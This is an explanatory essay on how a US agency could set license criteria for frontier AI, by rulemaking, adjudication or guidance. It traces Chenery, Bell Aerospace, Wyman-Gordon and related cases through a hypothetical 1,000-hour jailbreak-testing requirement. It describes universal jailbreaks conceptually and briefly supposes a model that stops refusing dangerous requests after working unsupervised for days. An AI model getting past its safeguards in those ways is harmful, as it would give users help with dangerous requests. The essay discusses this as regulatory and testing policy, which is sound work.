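# Rulemaking or case-by-case decisions: how a US agency could set license criteria for frontier AI

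## What a license criterion is and the three ways an agency can make one

A license is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A license criterion is a test that an applicant must meet to get or keep a license. In the United States, Congress usually sets a broad standard for granting a license and leaves a federal agency to work out what an applicant must show. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for reactors and the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft. If Congress told an agency to license the developers of frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models, the agency could set criteria in advance in a general regulation, develop them while deciding individual applications, or publish them as advice. The choice affects who learns of a criterion in time to object to it, and whom the agency can hold to it afterwards.

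As of early December 2026, no US statute licenses frontier AI developers. None of the bills in Congress that would require a license has become law, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states regulating AI without comprehensive federal legislation. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, but according to *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), these rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting rather than permission to operate. President Trump's executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for government access to models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing requirement. However, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,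 2026) calls the administration's framework a de facto licensing system.

### A hypothetical statute and two developers

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring the agency to grant a license if the developer gives "reasonable assurance" that deploying its model will not materially contribute to a catastrophe. Congress has left "reasonable assurance" undefined, as it often does with such phrases.

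Agency staff worry about jailbreaks. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters as a further safeguard. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak is a prompt method that can get help with nearly anything the developer meant to block. The staff therefore want a criterion that the agency will grant a license only if independent testers have spent 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak in the model and found none.

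Nobody could deduce that test from the words "reasonable assurance", because much of it is policy. Suppose testers of steady skill find universal jailbreaks in a model at an average rate of λ per hour, each find independent of the last. The chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is then e^(−1000λ). A model that yields one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours on average passes about 37 percent of the time, and a model that yields one per 334 hours still passes about 5 percent of the time. If the agency doubled the test to 2,000 hours, the 37 percent would fall to about 14 percent. These assumptions are generous, since attackers learn from one another and, after release, 10,000 users spending six minutes each will add another 1,000 hours of less expert attempts. To set the number of hours, the agency must judge how much remaining risk is tolerable and how much testing a developer should pay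 for. The staff must also decide who counts as independent, whether hours of automated attack count, and whether a method that defeats most of the safeguards is "universal".

The answers matter to two companies. Developer A has an application pending and chose its own tests before it knew of any 1,000-hour requirement. Developer B has not yet applied but will later.

### What the law calls a rule, an order and a license

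The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which Congress passed in 1946, sets the procedures of federal agencies and the terms on which courts review their work. Its definitions would cover almost any body that Congress might put in charge of AI licenses. An "agency" is any federal authority, even one within another agency, apart from Congress, the courts and a short list of others. A small office in the Department of Commerce would count, and so would a new independent commission. The definition of "license" in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* is just as broad: a permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission. It would still apply if officials called the permission a "clearance".

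A rule is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. The words "or particular" mean that a statement about a single company can be a rule. Congress gave the approval of future rates and corporate reorganizations as examples, and agencies often do that work one firm at a time. Because a rule can interpret law, the definition also covers documents in which an agency only explains how it reads a statute, without imposing anything new.

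An order is an agency's final disposition of any matter other than rulemaking, and adjudication is the process the agency uses to reach one. Adjudication therefore includes both a trial-like hearing before an administrative judge and a short letter refusing someone a permit.

A decision on a license application is an adjudication, because Congress wrote "including licensing" into the definition of an order. Without those words, licensing would be hard to classify. A license resembles a rule in that it authorizes future conduct and may carry conditions that last for years, but the agency gives it to one applicant, on that applicant's facts. The statute also defines licensing to include renewal, suspension, revocation, amendment and conditioning, so those decisions are adjudications too. The agency would be adjudicating if it refused Developer A a license for lack of 1,000 clean hours, or if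 it granted the license on condition that A repeat the test after every major update to the model.

None of this guarantees A a formal hearing. The APA requires one only where another statute calls for a decision on the record after an opportunity for a hearing. Otherwise, an agency can decide from written submissions, though it must complete a licensing proceeding within a reasonable time and must normally state its grounds, at least briefly, when it denies an application. How fully A could argue its case would depend mainly on what Congress wrote into the licensing statute.

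### Three instruments for one criterion

The agency could put the 1,000-hour test into a legislative rule, an order or a guidance document. A legislative rule has the force of law. To make one, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and issues a final rule with its reasons, a process called notice and comment. A guidance document is an agency statement of policy or interpretation without the force of law. It usually counts as a rule under the APA's broad definition, but Congress exempted interpretive rules and general statements of policy from notice and comment.

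| Instrument | Whom it binds | From when | Who may take part in making it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative rule | Every applicant within its terms, and the agency | A date the agency sets, normally at least 30 days after publication, until the agency amends or repeals the rule | Anyone, by commenting on the proposal |
| Order | The parties to the case; later applicants meet it as precedent | Normally the date of the order | The applicant, and others with a right to join or whom the agency admits |
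| Guidance document | No applicant, as a matter of law | No binding date; the agency can generally revise it without notice and comment | Nobody by right under the APA; the agency may invite comments |

With a legislative rule, the agency argues about the number once, in public. Developer B can challenge the figure of 1,000 hours before it has a model to license, and so can a testing firm, a university or a private citizen who thinks the figure is far too low. When B does apply, the dispute should narrow to whether the testers were independent and whether they found anything. The agency would also have to decide whether to exempt pending applications or require A, which applied before the rule existed, to run the test. The rule constrains officials as well as companies. While it stands, they cannot reject B for falling short of 2,000 hours or approve a favored applicant with 600, unless the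 rule allows exceptions.

Suppose instead that the agency denies A's application and explains in the order that it thinks fewer than 1,000 clean hours cannot give reasonable assurance. Developer A learns of the criterion from the denial, unless officials warned it during the review. The order does not bind Developer B, which was not a party, and a company that merely expects to apply some day has a weak claim to become one. But B would be foolish to ignore the order, because the agency will very probably cite it when B applies. B's first real chance to dispute the figure comes in its own case, before officials who have already committed themselves to it.

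A guidance document would cover A and B at the same time but would not bind either. The agency might announce that it will ordinarily accept 1,000 clean hours as reasonable assurance. Either developer could then offer something else, such as 500 hours of testing together with strict limits on who may use the model. The agency would have to consider that evidence on its merits and could not reject the application simply because it departed from the guidance. Companies often follow guidance anyway, since that is cheaper than arguing with the licensing office.

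An agency may invite public comment on guidance even when the law does not require it to. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that on July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission invited comment, by a vote of 2 to 0, on a draft policy statement about when federal law displaces state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. Public comment on a policy statement could not expand the commission's authority.

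### Deciding about a few and legislating for many

The APA's division between rules and orders resembles an older constitutional distinction, which the Supreme Court drew in two tax disputes from Denver. In the first, *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the land along it. Owners filed written objections with the city council, which confirmed the charges without a hearing. The Court held that this denied the owners due process of law, which required a chance to support their objections by argument, however brief, and if necessary by informal proof. The city could, however, decide to pave the street without a hearing, provided that the owners got one on the charges.

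In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a company challenged Colorado officials' decision to raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent, again without hearing the owners. The company lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, wrote for the Court that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give each of them a direct voice. He distinguished *Londoner* because it involved a small number of people who were exceptionally affected, each on individual grounds. People subject to a general measure, he reasoned, have to rely on their direct or indirect power over those who make it.

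The distinction seems easy to apply to AI licenses at first. Setting the 1,000-hour figure resembles the decision to pave the street or raise every valuation by 40 percent. Checking whether Developer A's model survived the test resembles setting the charge on a single lot, so A should have a chance to contest the result, for instance by showing that the supposed universal jailbreak worked on only a handful of prompts.

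In the Denver case, Holmes relied on both the large number of people affected and the generality of the question. A license criterion for frontier AI can raise a general question but affect only a few companies. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes laws that set rules "for just a few frontier AI companies", and legislative drafters often keep the group small on purpose. Anthropic's proposed framework, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. Suppose that five companies pass such a threshold. The agency could hear all five in a week, so Holmes's practical objection to individual hearings would be weak, even though the question of how many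 hours to require is general.

An agency may also base a general criterion on facts about one company. Suppose it requires 1,000 hours of testing because testers broke developer A's previous model after 900. A would want to dispute what happened in that test, and Londoner protects the right to a hearing on that kind of factual question. The agency would maintain that it was making policy for the whole industry. The law probably favors the agency here. In United States v. Florida East Coast Railway (1973), the Supreme Court upheld a charge on the use of freight cars that a federal commission had set without oral hearings, partly because the charge applied across the board and did not single out any railroad for its particular circumstances. A 1,000-hour test would likewise apply to every present and future applicant, including B. But if the test were so specific that only A's model could fail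 it, A would have a serious argument for an individual hearing, whatever the agency called the document.

Holmes's remark about political power also applies differently when the regulated group is a few very rich companies. They have access to Congress and the White House that Denver's property owners did not. The people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no individual grounds of the Londoner kind, and most of them would have no right to be heard in a proceeding on A's application. Notice-and-comment rulemaking would at least let them put their objections on the record.

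The same mixture occurs within individual decisions. When the agency denies A's license and announces the 1,000-hour test in its order, it settles one company's case and shows the other four companies in the market what to expect. The agency has in effect legislated through adjudication, a practice that the Supreme Court considered in SEC v. Chenery Corp. (1947) and largely left to the agency's discretion.

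## Why an agency may set criteria while deciding individual applications

The Chenery litigation began with a holding company's request for permission to reorganize. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the securities markets, power over holding companies that owned shares of local utilities. A holding company that wanted to reorganize under the Act had to submit a plan, and the SEC could approve it only if it found the plan "fair and equitable" to the people affected. Congress did not define the phrase. Such a company was therefore in much the same position as Developer A, which must persuade an agency that its model meets an undefined standard of "reasonable assurance".

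### The managers who bought stock

Federal Water Service Corporation controlled water, gas and electric companies in thirteen states and one foreign country. Its managers controlled it through a parent company that owned all the Class B common stock, the shares with the deciding votes. In November 1937 they filed a plan that would have given Class B holders a stake in the reorganized company. The SEC would not accept that, and two later plans with the same feature also failed. The fourth plan, filed in March 1940, canceled the Class B shares and gave nearly all of the new company to holders of preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of common stock for dividends.

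Meanwhile, the managers had been buying preferred stock through brokers. By June 1940 they had bought 12,407 of the 159,269 shares, about 8 percent. C. T. Chenery bought 8,618 of the 12,407, and other officers and directors bought the rest. The managers admitted that they bought the stock to protect their interests in the company. Under the fourth plan, their shares would have become more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock. The managers had paid about $328,000 for holdings that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million.

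The SEC found no fraud or concealment and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price, but it refused to approve the plan while their shares ranked equally with everyone else's. The company amended the plan so that the managers would surrender their shares for the purchase price plus 4 percent interest, and the SEC approved that version in September 1941 over the managers' objections. No statute, regulation or court decision had prohibited the managers from buying the shares.

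### The 1943 decision: an agency must stand on its own reasons

The managers won the first Supreme Court case, *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), because the SEC's order relied on precedents that did not support it. The SEC had claimed only to apply principles that courts had already established for fiduciaries, people legally obliged to act in others' interests. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Court, agreed that the managers were fiduciaries, but courts did not forbid a company's officers and directors to trade in its stock merely because of their positions.

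The government's lawyers offered the Court a better argument, that managers control the timing and terms of a reorganization and the SEC knew from long experience how they could abuse that control. Frankfurter accepted that the SEC had power to act on such grounds, but it had not done so, and a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave. He noted that an appeals court can affirm a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong legal reason, because sending the case back would waste time, but it cannot make a factual finding that only a jury may make. Frankfurter reasoned that a court likewise cannot make a policy judgment that Congress has assigned to an agency, so the Court sent the case back.

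This rule would protect Developer A against a careless denial. Suppose the agency rejects A's application because 1,000 hours of testing is "already standard practice", and A proves that it is not. Government lawyers might argue that the number is still sensible, because a model with frequent universal jailbreaks would rarely pass. The court could not uphold the denial on that ground, because the agency had not relied on it. A would win, but the same agency would then decide the application again.

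Frankfurter also remarked that the problem would have been "very different" if the SEC had issued a general rule and then applied it to Federal. In a letter to Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone nine days before the decision, Frankfurter (1943) explained that on this point he preferred innuendo to an explicit statement, which the SEC might read as a broad hint to issue such a rule. The managers later argued that the SEC's only remaining option was a general rule for future cases.

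Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by Stanley Reed and Frank Murphy. He thought the SEC's reasons were clear enough and that a remand would only make it use more words. He saw nothing wrong with proceeding case by case, since the ruling in a single case was "obviously a general advertisement to the trade".

### The 1947 decision: an agency may announce a standard in the case before it

When the case returned to the SEC, the reorganized company asked it to treat the managers' shares like everyone else's. Nobody offered new evidence, according to Hall Approved's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, which reproduces the next appeals court opinion. In February 1945 the SEC refused and reached the same result as before, this time relying on the statute and its own experience. It reasoned that a holding company's managers can influence its stock price through their decisions on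 dividends and accounts. During a reorganization they also write the plan, can amend it at any time and may learn early what the SEC thinks of it. Managers who are buying stock have a motive to use these powers to make other owners sell cheaply. The SEC did not accuse Federal's managers of this, but it thought it would be practically impossible to prove whether a buying program was honest, so it denied the profit whatever the motive.

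The appeals court ruled for the managers again, but the Supreme Court reversed it in June 1947. Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote the opinion. The managers argued that, without evidence of wrongdoing, the SEC could only make a rule for future reorganizations and had to approve theirs. Murphy replied that the SEC had to grant or deny the specific proposal in front of it. Congress had told the SEC to approve only fair and equitable plans, whether or not a regulation explained what that meant. If the SEC rightly concluded that this plan fell short, the lack of a regulation could not justify approving it.

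That step applies to AI licensing almost unchanged. If the agency does not believe A's evidence gives reasonable assurance, it cannot license the model merely because it has never said how much testing would be enough. It could write a rule first, but the APA would still require it to decide A's application within a reasonable time, and A would not welcome the delay.

Murphy conceded that rules were generally the better tool. An agency, unlike a court, can make law for the future, and he wrote that it should fill the gaps in a statute by rule "as much as possible". But he declined to require this, because an agency may meet a problem it could not reasonably have foreseen, it may lack the experience to turn a tentative judgment into a fixed rule, or the problem may be too specialized and variable for any general rule to cover. He concluded that the choice between a rule and an individual decision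 "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency".

The 1,000-hour test fits these reasons unevenly:

- **Unforeseen problems.** The agency's staff have worried about universal jailbreaks all along, so they could hardly claim surprise. They could if testers found, for instance, that A's model stops refusing dangerous requests after working unsupervised for several days, and nobody had thought to test for that.
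- **Lack of experience.** This reason fits much better. An agency that has reviewed two models does not know how long skilled testers usually need to find a serious flaw. If it put 1,000 hours into a regulation and the right number turned out to be 3,000, it would normally need another rulemaking to correct the mistake. With only a few large developers, it would also learn slowly.
- **Variety.** Models differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. But an agency that demands the same 1,000 hours from everybody evidently believes that one number will do. It would have a better claim to case-by-case treatment if it varied the hours with the model.

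Murphy gave these reasons why agencies must keep the power to decide case by case, but he did not require an agency to prove that one of them applied before using that power.

Another objection was that the SEC had announced its standard years after the managers bought their shares. Murphy answered that the first case to raise a question always has some retroactive effect, whether a court or an agency decides it. He said the harm of applying a new standard to past conduct must be weighed against the harm of a result that defeats the statute's purpose or conflicts with legal and equitable principles. He thought the dangers of managers buying stock during a reorganization might well outweigh their disappointment at losing the profit.

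### Jackson's dissent and the number of votes

Justice Robert Jackson, joined by Frankfurter, published his dissent in October 1947. He wrote that the evidence, the statute and the order had not changed since 1943, so the different result had to come from a change in the Court's controlling membership. Stone and Owen Roberts, who had been in the 1943 majority with Frankfurter and Jackson, had left the Court. Ballotpedia's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* lists Murphy, Black, Reed and Wiley Rutledge as the justices behind Murphy's opinion. Three of those four had dissented in 1943. Harold Burton agreed only with the result, and Chief Justice Fred Vinson and William O. Douglas took no part. The SEC therefore won five to two, but only four justices supported the reasoning that later courts quote. As Jackson pointed out, those four were a majority of the seven who sat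 but not of the full Court.

Jackson ridiculed Murphy for deferring to the SEC's experience while also writing that the SEC had never before confronted trading by managers during a reorganization. The criticism is only partly fair, because the SEC knew a great deal about reorganizations and how insiders exploited them. Similarly, after a few years an AI agency's staff would understand jailbreak testing well but have no experience with the particular weakness in A's new model.

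His other, more serious complaint was that people could not obey a law they had no means of discovering. The SEC had not prohibited such purchases before the managers made them, and it declined to prohibit them generally afterwards because an inflexible rule might be unfair, for example to managers who made incidental purchases with no thought of the reorganization. Jackson thought this let the SEC force managers to give up their stock in one case and overlook the same conduct in another, for reasons it did not disclose.

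An AI agency could make this mistake. If it told A only that its testing was "inadequate on the record as a whole", B would learn almost nothing from the order, and it would be hard to hold the agency to account if it later licensed a favored company with 600 hours. An order that gave the 1,000-hour figure and the reasons for it would answer much of the complaint, though it would still come too late to help A plan its tests.

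### Bell Aerospace and the limits that the Court left open

*NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974) removed any remaining doubts about the four signatures. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) conducts union elections and decides complaints of unfair labor practices. A union asked it to hold an election among 25 buyers, who purchased supplies for an aerospace plant in Wheatfield, New York. The buyers voted 15 to 9 for the union. The company refused to bargain, arguing that buyers were "managerial employees" whom federal labor law did not protect.

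The federal appeals court in New York held that the Board could change its position on buyers only by making a rule, because a long line of Board decisions had excluded them from unions. All nine justices of the Supreme Court disagreed, but they split five to four on whether the law covered managerial employees at all. The majority held that it did not and sent the case back for the Board to decide whether these buyers were managerial, which it could do without a rulemaking. Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion relied on the 1947 Chenery decision and on *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969). Chenery had not involved the APA's rulemaking provisions, but Powell treated it as analogous.

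Powell gave practical reasons for leaving the choice to the Board. Hundreds of thousands of buyers worked in tens of thousands of businesses, and their duties varied so widely that a general standard would have little use. Rulemaking would have let the Board hear from industry and labor more broadly, but the buyers and the company, who were most immediately affected, would have a full chance to be heard in their own case.

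Both reasons are weaker for frontier AI. An agency that licenses five companies cannot say there are too many varied cases for a general standard, and most of the people at risk would not be parties to a developer's application. Even so, *Bell Aerospace* would make it hard for A to win on procedure alone. Powell gave "great weight" to the Board's judgment about which method would work best, and a court would probably give similar weight to an AI agency's judgment if the agency explained why it wanted experience with several models before writing a rule.

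Powell wrote for the Court that relying on adjudication might sometimes be an abuse of discretion, and he identified facts that were absent but would have made the case harder. Nobody had shown that employers relied on the old decisions so heavily that a change would do them substantial harm. The Board was not imposing new liability for past actions taken in good-faith reliance on its pronouncements, and no fines or damages were at stake. Any harm was also speculative, because the Board had not yet finally decided whether the buyers were managerial. Powell did not say what a court should do when one of these facts is present.

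A footnote in the opinion would also help A. The company complained that it had not offered evidence on one test the Board applied, whether union membership would create a conflict of interest, because it had no fair notice of that test. The Court told the Board to consider reopening the record if the company offered new and relevant information. If A first learned of the 1,000-hour test when its application was denied, it could reasonably ask for the same chance to offer evidence.

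### When a new criterion may apply to the party in the case

An agency may have the power to announce a criterion in an individual decision but not to apply it to the company whose case it is deciding. The best-known test for whether it may apply the criterion to that company comes from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency decisions.

In 1966, workers at a Coca-Cola bottling company in Dallas went on strike, and the company permanently replaced many of them. After the strike ended in November, 242 jobs fell vacant over the next few months. The company filled them through newspaper advertisements and employment agencies, and told the union that it would consider any former striker who applied. The National Labor Relations Board's rule at the time let an employer treat a permanently replaced striker like any other applicant. In June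 1968, in a case about another employer, Laidlaw, the Board reversed itself and required employers to offer such vacancies to former strikers. In December 1970, it applied the Laidlaw rule to the bottling company's hiring in 1966 and 1967, and ordered the company to reinstate the strikers with back pay.

The court refused to enforce that part of the order. Judge Carl McGowan (1972), in *Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union v. National Labor Relations Board*, listed five considerations for deciding whether a new rule should reach back:

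1. whether the case is one of first impression;
2. whether the new rule departs abruptly from well-established practice or only fills a gap in unsettled law;
3. how far the party relied on the old rule;
4. how heavy a burden the retroactive order puts on the party;
5. how strongly the statute's purposes favor applying the new rule despite that reliance.

The first consideration favors applying a new rule to the first company that meets it, even though that company might seem to deserve the most sympathy. McGowan explained that a party whose efforts persuade an agency to change its law should benefit from the change, because otherwise parties would have less reason to challenge outdated doctrines. This reasoning supported the strikers who won the new rule in the Laidlaw case. It had less force in Coca-Cola's case, which came second.

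McGowan's reason does not fit licensing well. When the agency's own staff propose the 1,000-hour test, no private party has earned the benefit of having it applied to A. The reason would fit better if the agency had let a watchdog group join A's proceeding and the group had argued for the test. Agencies and courts may still treat A's case as one of first impression, but A could fairly reply that this should carry little weight.

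How much warning a company had also matters. Judge Henry Friendly, of the New York appeals court, had allowed the Board to apply the Laidlaw rule to past events, but McGowan distinguished that case. Its events came after a 1967 Supreme Court decision from which an employer could have guessed how the Board would rule, whereas Coca-Cola had acted before that decision. Similarly, a developer that had watched the agency demand 800 hours from one applicant and 900 from the next would struggle to argue that a demand for 1,000 was a surprise.

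Courts give agencies less latitude here than on the choice of procedure. McGowan treated the balance as a question of law on which a court owes the agency no overriding deference. The appeals courts do not all use the same test. In *Beneli v. NLRB*, the Ninth Circuit applied a five-factor test and approved the Board's decision to apply a new standard only to future cases, although the Board usually applies new standards to all pending cases. In a 2020 decision that Syfert lists among later citations to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, noted that it had not adopted the five factors. A's choice of court could therefore matter, unless Congress sent all challenges to AI licensing decisions to a single court.

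### Pending applications

Coca-Cola faced back pay for past conduct. License applicants usually ask about the future, and the D.C. Circuit has treated them less generously. Its 1997 decision in *Chadmoore Communications v. FCC* concerned mobile radio, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses. According to an opinion published by FindLaw, licensees ordinarily had one year to build their facilities, but in 1993 the FCC began allowing up to five years for wide-area systems. Chadmoore asked for three years in June 1995. That December the FCC denied the request based on newly adopted rules for wide-area licenses. RCR Wireless' *Appeals Court Considers an SMR Operator's Fate* reported that those rules did not take effect until 90 days later.

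Chadmoore lost. Judge James Buckley wrote for the court that the denial did not penalize Chadmoore for past conduct or add duties to transactions it had already completed. It also did not take away a right, because filing an application does not give a company a vested right to the existing criteria.

The same court took a similar view that year in *DIRECTV v. FCC*. The FCC had announced that if it reclaimed satellite channels from a permit holder, it would divide them among certain other permit holders. When it did reclaim some, it decided to auction them. EchoStar and other companies that had expected a share argued that the auction rule was retroactive, but the court rejected their claim. Those companies had stronger expectations than A would have, since the agency had told them in advance how it would distribute the channels.

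These cases involved new rules, whereas A would face its criterion in an individual order. The distinction probably would not help A much, because the denial would still affect only what A may do next.

### Denying Developer A a first license

A court that used the five factors would probably rule for the agency against A on a first application. It would have much more difficulty doing so if the agency had already licensed the model based on 300 hours of testing and later revoked the license because the model had not had 1,000.

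| Consideration | Agency denies A's first license | Agency revokes a license A already holds |
|---|---|---|
| First impression | Yes, if the agency announces the test in A's case | No, if the agency announced the test in an earlier case, such as B's |
| Departure or gap | Fills a gap, since nobody had defined "reasonable assurance" | Departs from the agency's own approval of A's 300 hours |
| Reliance | Slight, since A chose its tests without any rule to follow | Heavy, since A has signed customers and spent money on the strength of the license |
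| Burden | Cost of testing and delay | Loss of an operating business, unless A gets time to run the test |
| Statute's purposes | Strong, since nobody has shown that the model meets the standard | Strong if testers have found a serious jailbreak, weaker if only the number has changed |

The burden on a first-time applicant depends largely on what the agency does after announcing the test. Ten testers working 40 hours a week would finish 1,000 hours of testing in two and a half weeks. If the agency holds A's application open for that long, A has little to complain about except the risk of failing, which the test is meant to expose. If the agency instead denies the application and sends A to the back of a nine-month queue, a rival may release a better model before A's case is reviewed again.

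So the agency has good reason to tell A about the test during the review and invite a response. That would meet the concern about notice in the *Bell Aerospace* footnote and give the agency a record to defend in court. A might argue, for example, that 500 hours would be enough because its model will be available only to 40 vetted laboratories. The agency could reject that argument, but it would have to give its reason in its order, because under the 1943 *Chenery* decision its lawyers could not supply one later.

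A could win in court and still be denied a license. The Chenery managers first asked for approval in 1937, won in the Supreme Court in 1943 and finally lost in 1947. A utility will still be supplying water after ten years of litigation, but a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. A would therefore benefit more from an early warning about the criterion than from its right to a properly reasoned denial.

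### Revoking a license that Developer A already holds

Congress protected existing licensees more than applicants. Under the APA, an agency that wants to withdraw, suspend or revoke a license must normally first give the licensee written notice of the facts that may justify the action and a chance to show or achieve compliance. The agency may skip these steps if the licensee acted willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Courts also generally treat a license in use as property that the government cannot take away without due process. Applicants usually have a weaker claim to that protection.

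If the agency announced the 1,000-hour test in B's case and then applied it to A, it would ordinarily have to let A run the test before revoking A's license. Officials might use the safety exception to shut A down immediately, but A could answer that the same 300 hours had satisfied the agency when it granted the license, and that the model had not changed since. That answer would fail if testers had meanwhile found a jailbreak that gave users real help with a weapon.

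An agency can change its criteria after it has issued licenses. In *Celtronix Telemetry v. FCC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit upheld changes to the late-payment terms for companies that had already won radio licenses at auction. In 2006, the same court rejected radio operators' argument that a plan to move them to other frequencies was retroactive. The FCC had made both changes by general rule, and both governed what licensees would have to do from then on. An AI agency could likewise require every licensee to pass a 1,000-hour test within six months. Its legal position would be less certain if it issued an order imposing the test on A alone while A's competitors continued under the old terms.

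Congress could also avoid much of the difficulty by writing an end date into the license. According to the D.C. Circuit (2009), when a radio station stopped broadcasting, the FCC used to be able to give it temporary permission to stay silent or begin a revocation proceeding, which often included an evidentiary hearing. In 1996 Congress instead made a station's license expire automatically after 12 months off the air. An AI statute could make a license lapse after a year, or whenever the developer failed to file a current test result. A would then have to apply for renewal, although the APA would normally keep its old license in force while the agency considered a timely application.

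The agency would be in the weakest position if it used the new criterion to punish past conduct. Suppose it fined A for having deployed its model after only 300 hours of testing, when no rule or earlier decision required more and the agency had granted the license. The order would penalize conduct that the government had approved, and it would involve reliance, new liability and fines, which Powell specifically said were absent in *Bell Aerospace*. McGowan quoted a passage in which Friendly wrote that judges bristle when an agency condemns conduct it had earlier called fair, and bristle more when it adds a financial penalty.

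## How general a criterion an individual decision may announce

*Chenery* and *Bell Aerospace* let an agency announce a new criterion in an individual decision, but they did not settle how far that criterion may apply beyond the company in the case. The Supreme Court had divided over that question in *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969). In March 2026 a federal appeals court relied on the opinions in that case to reject one of the Labor Board's most important recent policies.

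### A requirement that spared the companies in the case

In 1966 the National Labor Relations Board decided *Excelsior Underwear*, in which unions that had lost elections complained that the employers had refused to give them the workers' names and addresses. The Board agreed that employers should have to supply these lists, so that workers could hear from both sides before voting. Because employers had been free to refuse until then, the Board applied the requirement only to elections arranged more than 30 days after the decision, and not to the companies in the case.

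The Board later ordered Wyman-Gordon, a Massachusetts manufacturer, to supply a list before an election at its plant. The company refused, arguing that the Board had made the *Excelsior* requirement without notice and comment. The Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two, although six justices thought the Board had acted improperly in *Excelsior*.

Justice Abe Fortas, writing for four of the seven, thought the Board had made a rule in *Excelsior*, because it had told all employers what to do in the future and had required nothing of the companies before it. In his view, an agency could not use an adjudication to avoid the APA's rulemaking procedures. He still voted to enforce the order against Wyman-Gordon, because the Board had directed that company to hand over a list in its own case, which the Board could plainly do by adjudication. Justices William O. Douglas and John Marshall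 Harlan agreed with him about *Excelsior* but would not enforce an order that depended on it.

Justices Hugo Black, William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall supplied the other three votes. Black saw *Excelsior* as an ordinary adjudication. The unions had asked for lists, the employers had objected, and the Board had agreed with the unions. It excused the employers only because they had relied on its earlier practice, and Black did not think that excusing them turned the decision into a rule.

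Suppose an AI agency licenses Developer A on 600 hours of testing and announces in the same order that every later applicant will need 1,000. Six of the nine justices in 1969 would have called that announcement a rule made without the proper procedure. Yet seven voted to enforce an order that relied on an announcement of that kind. Developer B might therefore prove that the announcement in A's case was improper and still lose, if the agency imposed the 1,000-hour requirement in B's own case.

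### The distillery and the Cemex standard

Workers at Brown-Forman's Woodford Reserve distillery in Versailles, Kentucky, earned much less than workers at competing distilleries. A raise of $1 an hour in 2022 did not satisfy them, and by October a majority of the production workers had signed cards authorizing the Teamsters union to represent them. Managers then announced another raise of $4 an hour, extended merit raises to new and recently promoted workers, and relaxed the rules on holiday leave. A week before the election, they handed out bottles of bourbon. The union lost by 45 votes to 14.

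The Board found that the company had unlawfully used these benefits to discourage support for the union, and ordered it to bargain with the union despite the vote. In *Brown-Forman Corp. v. NLRB* (2026), a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, unanimously accepted the finding of misconduct but split two to one over the bargaining order.

The Supreme Court had approved such orders in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969), generally if the employer's misconduct had made a fair second election unlikely. The Board used that test until August 2023, when it adopted one that is stricter on employers in a case about the concrete company Cemex. Under the new test, the Board will order an employer to bargain if its unfair labor practices are serious enough to set aside an election, whether or not a second election could be fair.

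The central issue on appeal was how the Board arrived at the new test. At Cemex, at least 207 of about 366 drivers had signed union cards, but the union lost the election by 179 votes to 166. The Board first applied the *Gissel* test, found that a fair second election was unlikely and ordered Cemex to bargain. It set out the new test only after that. It applied the new test to Cemex too, but acknowledged that this added no violation or remedy.

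### A policy must resolve the parties' own dispute

Judge David McKeague, joined by Judge Richard Griffin, held that the Board had exceeded its power to adjudicate. They accepted that an agency may make policy in an individual decision and later use it as precedent. But they held that the agency must base the policy on the facts of the dispute before it, and must make the policy in order to resolve that dispute.

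The Cemex standard failed both requirements. The Board had just found the old test adequate for Cemex, and it justified the new standard by decades of experience with other employers. It also wrote that the new standard would deter employers from misconduct in future campaigns, and the majority thought that a policy with that purpose belonged in a rule. Applying the standard to Cemex did not save it, because the Board had not needed it to decide the case.

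The Board had based its order against Brown-Forman only on the Cemex standard and had not explained why events at the distillery called for it. Under the 1943 *Chenery* decision, a court could not uphold the order on any other ground. The majority concluded that *Wyman-Gordon* did not require it to enforce the order anyway. It reasoned that sending *Wyman-Gordon* back in 1969 would have been pointless because earlier Supreme Court decisions had already endorsed the practice of requiring lists, whereas no such decision had endorsed the Cemex standard.

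This reasoning would give B a better chance than *Wyman-Gordon* does. If the agency denied B a license merely by citing the 1,000-hour passage in A's order, and that passage had played no part in deciding A's case, a court following the majority would send B's application back to the agency. The agency could then adopt the same 1,000 hours for B, as long as it gave reasons connected with B's model.

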